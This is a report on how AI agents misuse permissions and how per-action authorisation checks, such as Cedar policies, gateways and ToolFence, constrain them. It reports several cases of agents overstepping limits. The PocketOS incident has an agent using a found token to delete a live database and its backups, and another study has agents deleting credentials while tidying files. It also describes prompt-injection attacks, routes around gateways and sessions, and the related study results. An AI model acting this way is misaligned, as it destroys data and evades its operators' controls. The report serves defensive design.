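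In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They also tested three small models without the tool errors. Two of these, both Qwen models, used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6% of scenarios, whereas they made over-privileged choices in 57% and 63% with the errors. The 30% figure therefore applies to agents whose tools keep failing and would be a poor estimate for agents whose tools work.

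In another respect, the original measure is too lenient. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Including those cases changes the results for several models. The table gives percentages of scenarios from the rerun, with the errors present.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool | Finished without one, after instruction and labels |
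|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Kimi K2.5 eventually used a powerful tool in 87% of scenarios, although it looks fairly restrained in the first column. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. That behaviour is safe, but the model finished only about a fifth of its tasks by any route.

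For the last column, the researchers told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. They also labelled each tool with its type of access and a score from 1 to 10. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. An agent would try each of the three ordinary tools once and escalate when they all failed. The instruction and labels together worked much better, although GPT-5.2 and Claude finished more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both. Even at its best, Qwen3.5-397B completed only half the scenarios without a powerful tool. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforced limits but cannot replace them.

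Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on email, online shopping and file management. Each agent first chose a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and tools, and then chose tools within it. The researchers found substantial over-privilege at both stages. The ten models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to Tu and Tu's *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

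### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also pick a suitable tool and then do something nobody requested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, an old settings file, contains the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding products in the study deleted the credentials.

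The share of runs with at least one such action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and model. The product made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. The study disabled the products' permission checks, so the higher figures describe agents that can act freely. Those figures are probably also a little too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the scoring program had flagged were acceptable, and the program had missed none.

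Stating the limits of a task in the prompt can help keep an agent within them. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorised. When the researchers removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios. The benefit was only 2.6 percentage points across the main set of tasks, where the wording and files also varied. Users also rarely list everything an agent may not touch, and doing so reliably would already be much of the work of writing a policy.

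### Credentials the agent finds

Besides using the permissions it was given, an agent that can read files may find passwords and tokens that belong to other people or programs. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as everything it can cause a system to do, including through any credential within its reach. The agent with 42 permissions has far more than that if it can read a file that contains an administrator's token.

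*SNARE* (2026) describes a test in which the user asks an agent only to migrate an old database to a new structure. All four combinations of agent and model leaked the live system's credentials during the migration. Agents took some unauthorised action in 19.5% of 10,000 runs of different harmless tasks. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

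It has happened in ordinary use, though. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account soon afterwards, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, as quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It then found an API token that was unrelated to the task but had "blanket authority" over Railway's interface. The agent deleted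 both the database and the backups, which were on the same volume, with one request that took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found the token stored locally and that the request was properly authenticated. Railway recovered the data. It also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

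A narrower role for the agent's own identity would not have prevented this, because the agent used a different credential. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that nobody can misuse a credential that an administrator withholds, however capable the agent, because the credential "won't exist in the system". At PocketOS, a powerful credential did exist where the agent could read it. Limiting what an agent can do therefore includes removing such tokens from its reach and restricting what each token can do, in case one remains.

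Other agents have caused damage with access that people gave them directly. In 2025, according to Qu and colleagues, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

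### Are these just ordinary access errors?

Abdelwahab points out that Railway's interface handled the deletion as it would have handled one from a developer's command line or an automated deployment. On this view, PocketOS suffered an ordinary access error. Anyone with that token could have deleted the volume, and a script with the wrong volume number would have deleted it just as fast.

Excessive access caused serious harm long before agents existed. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite the breach at the bank Capital One, where a wildcard permission exposed more than 700 storage buckets. The overprivileged applications in their study were also fixed programs, not agents. The obvious remedies work whoever or whatever sends the request. A token that could not delete volumes would have saved PocketOS's database, as would a 48-hour delay on the deletion. Backups on a separate volume would have made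 the loss much less serious.

The objection is weaker when it comes to how likely anyone is to use the excess permissions. A script that meets mismatched credentials normally stops with an error, and it searches the disk for another token only if a programmer wrote that step. A person might search and find the same token, but Parkinson and colleagues observe that excess authority persists because the people who hold it never use most of it. This is partly why organisations have been able to tolerate broad roles. In the experiments with failing tools, many models responded to an obstacle by trying whatever else was available, and an agent that does this is much more likely to use those permissions.

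None of these experiments tested people in the same scenarios. Engineers also use the administrator tool when the ordinary one keeps failing, and nobody has measured whether they do it less often than agents. Still, agents can do far more tasks than a person. Even at 0.2%, the lowest rate Qu and colleagues found, an organisation that runs 10,000 tasks a month would see about 20 unrequested actions.

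Treating the problem as an access error is also misleading because, for some tasks, a correctly sized role wouldn't solve it. In Qu and colleagues' example, an agent needs permission to delete files in the directory it is tidying. That permission covers the old credentials as well as the junk, so a role with only the permissions the task required would still have let the agent delete the credentials. An administrator could instead grant permission to delete only the two junk files, but would first have to work out which files were junk, which was most of the task.

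## How per-action authorisation works

A permission to delete files in a directory covers every file in it, so protecting one file requires a decision about the specific deletion. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "complete mediation" among their design principles for secure systems, which means that a system should check every access to every object against the authority of whoever requests it. Surapani and colleagues apply this principle to tool calls. They count anything a model causes another system to do as a tool call, even reading data, although a harmless lookup needs less scrutiny than a payment.

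Cloud services already evaluate every request, so per-action authorisation mostly adds a check closer to the agent, where the call's arguments and the task behind it are available.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a user asks an operations agent to restart the web server because the staging website is hanging. The model produces a tool call, restart_server, with the argument "staging-web-2". At this stage the call is only a proposal. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents, designed so that the model proposes actions and the program hosting it decides which of them to carry out.

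An enforcement point then intercepts the call and either lets it through or stops it. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, the enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its tools. A prompt instruction such as "never restart production servers" is not an enforcement point, because nothing stops the call if the model ignores the instruction. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but point out that a model that usually complies offers no guarantee and leaves no record of a decision.

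The enforcement point sends the facts about the call to a decision point, which checks the call against policy. The two can be parts of one product or separate services.

| Fact | In the example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent, or the user it acts for | A signed token |
| Action | Restart a server | The tool call |
| Resource | The gateway that offers the tool | The gateway's configuration |
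| Arguments | The server name "staging-web-2" | The model |
| Task | Fix the staging website | The user's message or a ticket |
| Circumstances | The time and the agent's earlier calls | A clock and a log |

AgentCore treats the gateway as the resource and the server's name as an argument, while other systems may treat the server itself as the resource. The sources in the last column matter more than these labels, because a model cannot alter a signed token but does write the arguments. It may also write the statement of purpose if the surrounding software has no better source. Surapani and colleagues warn that a decision may then rest on "attributes produced by the very model it governs".

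An authorisation check can return allow, deny or ask. Many policy engines return only the first two, so developers have to implement "ask" outside the engine. For example, the enforcement point can hold a refused call, request approval from someone entitled to give it, and resubmit the call with the approval as an additional input. Surapani and colleagues suggest using a risk score to decide which otherwise permitted actions need approval. They would keep absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company, out of the scoring.

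If the request is allowed, the gateway runs the tool and returns its result. If it is denied, the agent gets an error message instead. In the sample message in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the stated reason is that no policy applies to the request. After reading the error, the agent may try another tool. Yang and colleagues saw many models turn to more powerful tools after ordinary errors, and a refusal could well have the same effect. Denying one request therefore protects little unless requests to use the alternative tools are also checked.

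### A policy for restarting servers

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing policies of this kind. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, each policy permits or forbids an action and specifies the principal, action and resource it covers. It can also add a condition on other facts, including the tool's arguments. The two policies below, with identifiers shortened, let an agent restart staging servers and stop everyone from deleting storage through the gateway.

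```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ops-agent",
  action == Action::"restart_server",
  resource == Gateway::"ops-tools"
)
when { context.input.server like "staging-*" };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_storage",
  resource
);
```

The "like" operator compares text with a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any characters. Like AWS's IAM system, Cedar lets a forbid policy override any permit and denies a call that no policy permits. Under these rules, three calls by the agent have the following results.

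| Call | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| restart_server, "staging-web-2" | Yes | No | Allow |
| restart_server, "prod-db-1" | No, the name does not fit | No | Deny |
| delete_storage, "staging-logs" | No | Yes | Deny |

A role that allowed the agent to restart servers would have let it restart the production database. Cedar denies this call because of its argument, even though the tool is the right one.

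The attempt to delete storage would fail even without the second policy, because nothing permits it. That policy guards against later mistakes. If an administrator later adds a policy that permits the agent to do everything, the agent still cannot delete storage. But it can restart the production database, because only the default denial prevented that.

The policies also affect which tools the agent can see. When an agent asks an AgentCore gateway for a list of tools, AWS includes each tool that policy would permit it to call in at least some circumstances. This agent's list would include restart_server but not delete_storage. A particular call to a listed tool may still fail.

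A carefully written cloud role could have made the same distinction between servers. AWS can test a resource's tags, so a customer could tag the staging servers and allow restarts only for those. That would be more reliable than matching names, because AWS looks up the tag itself, and someone may give a production server a name that begins with "staging-". Argument checks are more useful where the cloud service has no suitable condition. AWS gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, and only up to $500. A role can control who may run the refund program, but the cloud's permission system can't check the amount.

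In AWS's refund example, the stated rule allows refunds of $500 or less, but the policy requires an amount below 500, so John could not refund exactly $500. This error only blocks a legitimate refund. The engine would enforce an error in the other direction just as consistently, allowing an action the company meant to block.

Authorising a call also doesn't control everything the tool then does. If restart_server stops a machine and starts it again, AWS erases any temporary disks the machine has, so the agent can destroy data through a call that the policy permits. General-purpose tools make this worse. If the administrator also permits the tool that can run any AWS operation, the agent could delete storage by passing that operation to the tool as an argument. The forbid policy would not match this call because it names delete_storage.

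### Adding the task and the history

Neither policy refers to a task, so they allow the agent to restart "staging-web-2" whether the instruction came from a user or from a web page.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes a way to consider the user's request when deciding whether to authorise an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and an attacker plants a message elsewhere with a different account number. A rule that checks the tool or the amount would allow the attacker's payment, because both are what the user's request calls for. The difference is that the attacker's account number came from the planted message instead of the bill.

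Before the agent reads anything from outside, ToolFence uses a separate model to turn the user's request into permissions for that one task. This model receives only the request and tool descriptions from a trusted source. Each permission specifies a tool, its permitted effect, where its sensitive arguments must come from, and at what stage and how often it may be called. In the example, the recipient must come from the named bill.

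A conventional program then checks every proposed call against those permissions. It uses a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can occur only when the right tokens are in place. The user's request creates a token for the payment. Text that a tool returns goes to a separate part of the diagram and cannot create a payment token. Paying the right recipient uses up the token, so a second attempt at the same payment fails.

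The initial permissions may not cover every step a task requires. For example, if a user asks for a reply to an email with a certain file attached, the agent may first have to search a shared drive, which the separate model did not include in the permissions. ToolFence sends a call like this to an isolated reviewing model. If that model judges the step necessary, it issues a limited permission and the program checks the call again. ToolFence therefore depends on one model to set the initial permissions and another to review missing ones. If the first model misinterprets the request, the program will enforce the wrong permissions. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about PAuth, which also derives permissions from requests in ordinary language. They warn that the wording may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

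Whether an action should be allowed can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable alone, but not one after the other. An ordinary Cedar policy evaluates each call separately, so AWS developed Dogwood, an open-source language that builds on Cedar and, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, bases decisions on earlier events in the session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives three examples: a limit of five tool calls per session, a rule that tool A must come before tool B, and a ban on calls to outside services once the agent has accessed sensitive data.

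These rules depend on identifying the session reliably. The gateway doesn't create the session's identifier, so the customer's application has to send the same one with every request. An agent that could set the identifier itself could presumably start a new session after its fifth call and get five more. InfoQ (2026) describes other drawbacks of Dogwood. The system has to store events, its decisions can take longer as the log grows, and Cedar's tools for analysing policies mathematically don't work on conditions about past events.

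### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues list six places for an enforcement point and find a recurring trade-off. A check near the model has more information about the task than one near the resource, but it is easier to avoid.

| Place | Information available | What an agent with a direct credential can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The conversation, the plan and each proposed call | Run a script that uses the credential without making a further tool call |
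| A gateway in front of the tools | The caller's token, the tool, its arguments and perhaps the session's history | Send the request straight to the cloud service |
| The cloud service | The credential's identity, the operation and the current state of the resource | Nothing to avoid the check, but a powerful credential passes it |

Normally, only the agent's own software has the whole conversation, so it is the best place to check whether the user wanted the web server restarted. Jin and colleagues' software works at this level, checking permissions before each action, asking for confirmation where necessary and recording what happened. They do not claim that it guarantees safety. Its weak point is any tool that runs commands, because a check may approve "run this script" without establishing what the script does, and the script can then read a token from a file and use it. An agent that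 can edit the check's configuration files can also change the rules.

A gateway runs outside both the model and the application. AWS argues that this creates a single checkpoint that the model cannot bypass and that an auditor can verify without examining the application's code. The claim holds for traffic that goes through the gateway. The agent at PocketOS sent its deletion request directly to Railway's interface, so a gateway in front of its official tools would never have received it. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), found a similar limit in the documentation for Greenlight, AWS's new product for controlling agents. Greenlight's permission analysis covers the gateway that the customer specifies but does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another one.

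AgentCore checks calls to MCP tools against policy, but it always allows requests for MCP "resources" (data that a server offers for reading), even when they go through the gateway. If a company published its salary records as a resource, there would be no policy check on who read them, but there would be if the same records were behind a tool.

Customers can stop the agent from bypassing the gateway by giving the cloud credentials only to the gateway, blocking the agent's network access to everything except the gateway, and having the cloud service reject requests from any identity other than the gateway's. Ordinary cloud permissions then make the gateway unavoidable. The arrangement fails if the agent can still reach even one old administrator token.

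The cloud service receives the request whichever route it takes, and it has current information about the resource, such as a tag that marks a server as production. However, it ordinarily has no information about the conversation and may have no sign that an agent is involved. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell the service about the agent. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a session identifier in the settings of any program they start. Software on the engineer's laptop can detect this identifier and ask the company's sign-in service for a token that records the agent and session. AWS can now include those details in its activity log.

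Steele's method assumes that agents do not hide their identity, which is reasonable for tracing what an agent did by accident. An attacker who controlled the agent could remove the identifier before requesting a token and would then look like the engineer. A rule that gives agents fewer permissions than engineers would need stronger evidence of whether an agent or an engineer is making the request.

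Surapani and colleagues recommend checking actions in several places, since each place lacks something. For the restart, the agent's software could compare the call with the user's request, the gateway could check the server's name, and the cloud service could check the server's tag.

### Failures, caching and changes after the check

If a decision point is unreachable or wrongly configured, the enforcement point has to either block the call ("fail closed") or let it through ("fail open") without a decision. AgentCore fails closed in at least two situations. AWS warns that if the gateway's own role lacks the permissions it needs to consult the policy engine, the gateway denies all tool calls, even those the customer's policies permit. If a policy depends on history and a request has no session identifier, the request fails with an error.

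Failing closed is the obvious choice for deleting storage but less obvious for restarting a server, because an outage that breaks the policy engine could then also stop an agent from repairing a website. The emergency route that people use when temporary grants fail should therefore also work without the policy engine.

AgentCore's gateway has a log-only mode, which records whether a policy would allow or deny each call but blocks nothing. This is useful for finding out how many legitimate calls a new policy would stop. If nobody switches the gateway to enforcement afterwards, which is easy to overlook, the log will show denials for actions that went ahead.

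Caching saves time by reusing an earlier authorisation decision. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of it in 1975 because authority may change after the system stores the decision. The cache also has to store everything the decision depended on. If a gateway stores only that the operations agent may call restart_server, it will reuse a decision made for "staging-web-2" when the agent asks to restart "prod-db-1", without checking the new argument. Even if the cache includes the arguments, a permission that an administrator withdraws may keep working for up to five minutes with a five-minute cache.

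Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by storing rules instead of answers. Once the reviewing model has approved a kind of step, ToolFence reuses the approved rule without repeating the slow model review, but the program still runs a fast check on the actual arguments of each call.

Circumstances may also change between the check and the action. Suppose the gateway approves restarting a staging server at 10:00:00, an engineer turns it into a production server at 10:00:02, and the restart happens at 10:00:03. The approval is out of date by the time the server restarts. The gap is much smaller if the cloud service checks the server's tag as it carries out the restart.

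For long tasks, the gap may be hours, as with the purchase approval that remained in place after its project was cancelled. Surapani and colleagues call this "authorization decay". They suggest credentials that work for one call only, limits on the number of uses, and fresh checks at set points in the task. They also warn against asking for approval too often, since tired users tend to choose "remember my approval", which recreates a broad standing permission.

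Agents often send several calls at once, which can let them exceed a limit on total transfers. InfoQ describes AWS's example of a policy that caps transfers at $5,000. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has finished. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, so all three go through and the agent moves $6,000. If the policy is changed by one word to add up requests instead, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway denies it. Counting requests is safer, but a failed transfer may still use up part of the limit, depending on how the policy treats failures.

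### Carrying authority along a chain of services

One request often passes through several agents and services, which can fail to pass on its limits. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It has checked the caller's identity, but has no way to check that the user only asked for a summary. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

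NIST points to three specifications that could help, each dealing with a different part of the chain.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, make the original grant more precise. An application can ask for permission to transfer $100 to Bob, instead of permission to make transfers in general, and the resulting token can carry the details the user approved. This helps only if the service that receives the token can interpret those details and compares them with the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a major internet standards body, made the extension a proposed standard in May 2023 as RFC 9396.

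Transaction Tokens are meant to preserve the limits from one service to the next. A company's system exchanges the incoming credential for a short-lived signed token that records who started the transaction and what it is for. Each service passes the token on, and the next can check its part of the transaction against it. In the invoice example, the token would record a request to read invoices, and the payment service could refuse to pay. The IETF's OAuth working group has been drafting the specification, and NIST describes the group as still "looking at ways" to carry this context through chains of people and agents.

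AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the request that an enforcement point sends to a decision point. The request contains the subject, the action, the resource and any further context, and the response is yes or no, possibly with additional information such as a reason. A gateway from one company can therefore use a policy engine from another. NIST treats AuthZEN as a specification that organisations can already use. AuthZEN has no separate response for "ask", so the gateway and the policy engine must use the same convention for expressing it in the additional information.

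All three carry or compare facts that come from another source. If the first agent in the chain records the wrong purpose, a Transaction Token will deliver it, with a valid signature, to every later service.

### What the main clouds offer

AWS made its policy feature for AgentCore generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security teams can use it to set rules for tools and their inputs without changing the agent's code. They can write the rules in Cedar, or in plain English for the service to translate. AWS says the service checks the translated policies against the tools' specifications and flags any that seem too broad or too narrow.

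AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promotes "deterministic enforcement", meaning the same facts and the same policy always produce the same decision. Customers can add interceptors for checks that need more than Cedar. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes these as the customer's own code running before or after each tool call. An interceptor could, for instance, look up whether a ticket is still open. It is also one more program that can fail, and if it changes an argument after the policy check, the tool receives a call that was not checked.

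In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which helps customers write and test policies. Pogorelec (2026) explains how it works in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Software then uses mathematical logic to check for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, customers can see which past calls it would have blocked. Greenlight installs the approved policies on an AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. It denies access to tools and network destinations by default.

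Dickson considers testing rules before they take effect to be the new part, since AgentCore already enforced rules outside the agent. The software works through the possible orders of tool calls, including combinations nobody thought of, and looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. However, CBINEWS reports several limits that AWS documents. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule that mentions one spelling of a value does not cover another. This matters most for prohibitions, because a call with an unexpected spelling stops if it fails to match a permit policy but may go ahead if it fails to match a forbid policy. Dickson adds that mathematics can show that a company's rules are consistent but not that they are the right rules.

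AWS also released a preview of separate identities for agents and other software in its IAM system (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*). AWS compares a running program with a template before issuing its credentials, which last at most an hour in one format and 12 hours by default in another. A decision point can therefore rely more on the identity of the principal making a request. Amazon Bedrock Gateway, previewed the same week, is a different product from the similarly named AgentCore gateway. It limits how much a user or role can spend on models (KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*), but does not check what an agent does with its tools.

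Dickson compares Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, with AgentCore's policy feature because both allow or block an agent's actions from outside the agent. Surapani and colleagues write that Google gives agents built on its platform a separate credential and OAuth scope for each tool, while Azure gives agents built on its platform a managed identity with a role. They conclude that the access systems of AWS, Google and Azure can restrict which operations an agent performs, but do not link a call to the user's task, preserve the chain of delegation or take earlier calls into account. AWS's temporal policies now take into account earlier calls in the same session. To link a call to its task, a customer still has to supply the task as a fact and write a policy that uses it.

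## What per-action checks prevent and what they miss

An AWS customer can check the arguments of every call at a gateway, but only after setting up the gateway and writing the policy. Developers often connect a model to its tools with a framework, a library of ready-made code, and what gets checked then depends on the framework's defaults. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three frameworks. All three control which tools an agent can call, but none checks argument values by default.

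Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. When a model proposes a call in LangChain or LlamaIndex, the framework looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments. It may first check their format, such as whether an account number is text, but it doesn't check whether the agent is allowed to pay that account. Stripe's toolkit, which is for agents that handle payments, lets developers restrict an agent to certain operations, but within those it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

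These are default settings in published code. Developers can add their own check or a human approval step, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that the audit did not cover. Mellafe Zuvic also demonstrated the gap on a simulated shop, using a fixed model output that contained a call to redirect the shop's payouts to an unknown account. LangChain executed the call and changed the account. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own check, blocked the same call when placed in front of the tool, because the account was not on the shop's list.

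### Results on test attacks

Researchers usually test per-action checks by planting misleading instructions in material an agent reads, then counting how often the agent does something its user did not authorise. They also count how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

In ToolFence, a model writes permissions for each task and a conventional program enforces them. Li and colleagues tested it on four test sets and reported these percentages for agents running Qwen3-max.

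| Test set | Attacks that succeeded, no check | Attacks that succeeded, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no check | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (text from outside sources) | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| ASB (outside text and stored memories) | 40.2 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 38.1 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| AgentLAB (long tasks) | 76.3 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

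The check was much less effective on long tasks. Misleading text that appears in several places can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and ToolFence's reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission. Even so, when misleading text was present in AgentLAB, the check raised the share of user tasks that agents completed from 35.1% to 50.3%.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, with Llama 3.3 as the agent on ASB. The full system let 5.1% of attacks succeed, compared with 24.0% without the check on argument values. Without the reviewing model, which adds permissions that the first model left out, attacks still rarely succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks instead of 44.3%. They also tried having a model judge every call, with no fixed rules, which let 7.0% of attacks succeed and took twice as long as the full system.

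ScopeGate relies on rules an operator writes in advance, which set the tools the agent may call, the values it may use and how much it may pay. It refused all 48 unauthorised calls that Mellafe Zuvic constructed. It also refused all 29 that another model produced over 40 rounds, in which that model was told why earlier calls were refused. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was not a valid number, because the comparison with the spending ceiling did not catch it.

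*Progent* (2025) describes an earlier system in which either a person writes the rules on tools and arguments, or a model drafts them from the user's task and updates them as the work goes on. A conventional program enforces the rules and works out whether each update widens or narrows the agent's permissions. Shah and Kathrotia add that a wider permission needs approval. Progent's developers evaluated it on AgentDojo and ASB, two of the test sets that Li and colleagues later chose.

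For all three systems, the test results come from the developers. Other researchers created AgentDojo and ASB, which makes it harder to fit a system to those tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports correct decisions in all 20 of its scenarios, but its developers wrote the scenarios and the rules together. They accept that the result shows the software follows its rules, not that the rules cover what would happen in use.

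*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested a check that allowed a coding agent to change a file only if the change passed every condition. A model from another company wrote 124 new test cases without any details of the check. The check let through 35 of the 79 faulty changes among them. It had no condition for the faults it missed, so making the existing conditions stricter would not have helped.

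### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies full invoice rows into report.csv, then proposes sending it to the auditor. A check on that call has the tool, the recipient and the file name, which are all acceptable. To detect the violation, it would also need the file's history.

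Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this history. When an agent creates a file, the monitor records the origins of everything that went into it:

origins of the new file ⊇ origins of input 1 ∪ origins of input 2 ∪ …

The monitor keeps a record of every origin, even when it cannot determine whether the agent copied anything sensitive. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares these origins with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In the tests, a call went ahead only if the monitor returned "allowed".

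The researchers tested their monitor with two small models on email, document and purchasing tasks. The agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack without the monitor, compared with 6 and 7 with it. Completed ordinary tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps.

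Keeping a running total can sometimes catch what per-action checks miss. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited amount overall. With no check, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A check that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 of 60. A check that kept a running total stopped every run that would have exceeded the limit and blocked none of 120 legitimate runs. An agent running Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit, even without a check.

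Pandey and colleagues also prove that any check that examines one run at a time must either miss some violations or raise false alarms. Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy times influence which slots it offers. On Monday the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers a slot at 10. When the meeting is a confidential job interview and the calendar is otherwise identical, the assistant offers 11. Both slots are free in both calendars, so either offer is fine on its own. Only comparing the two runs shows that the assistant's choice depended on the interview.

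For two runs r and s with the same request, the rule is:

if A(r) = A(s), then O(r) = O(s)

Here A is the information the assistant may use, in this case the free and busy times, and O is what it offers. Any run satisfies this rule when compared with itself, so every run is compliant on its own. A check that never flags a compliant run therefore cannot flag any single run, even one that belongs to a pair that breaks the rule.

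The researchers confirmed this with nine models acting as the check. When the models judged one step at a time, eight never blocked the violation in 30 attempts, and the ninth blocked it three times. When they received both runs together, eight models identified the violation every time and the ninth did so 17 times. None of the six published protection systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs this way.

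An organisation could compare runs afterwards, or accept some false alarms. It could also give the assistant only free and busy times, so the reasons cannot affect its choice. Here, this narrower permission works better than a check on each action.

Permissions can also combine across agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) considers an agent that can write to a resource that another agent reads. Neither permission looks dangerous alone, but the first agent may be able to influence how the second uses its access. Parisel proposes mapping these connections and counting the second agent's permissions as part of the first agent's reach. This method for finding risky combinations is theoretical, and Parisel does not measure how often they cause harm. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps remaining in authorisation for agents.

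### Out-of-date approvals and facts

An action that was permitted when an agent planned it may no longer be permitted when the agent carries it out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which the owner withdraws approval after an agent has prepared a software deployment. A check of only the software and its destination still passes, because neither has changed, and the deployment goes ahead. To stop it, the service has to check the approval again as it makes the change.

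Santos-Grueiro found five security advisories for the agent products Cursor and OpenClaw in which an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. In one case, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The makers have fixed all five. The versions of LangChain's human approval feature and the OpenHands development kit that Santos-Grueiro examined also run an approved call without checking the approval again.

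Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

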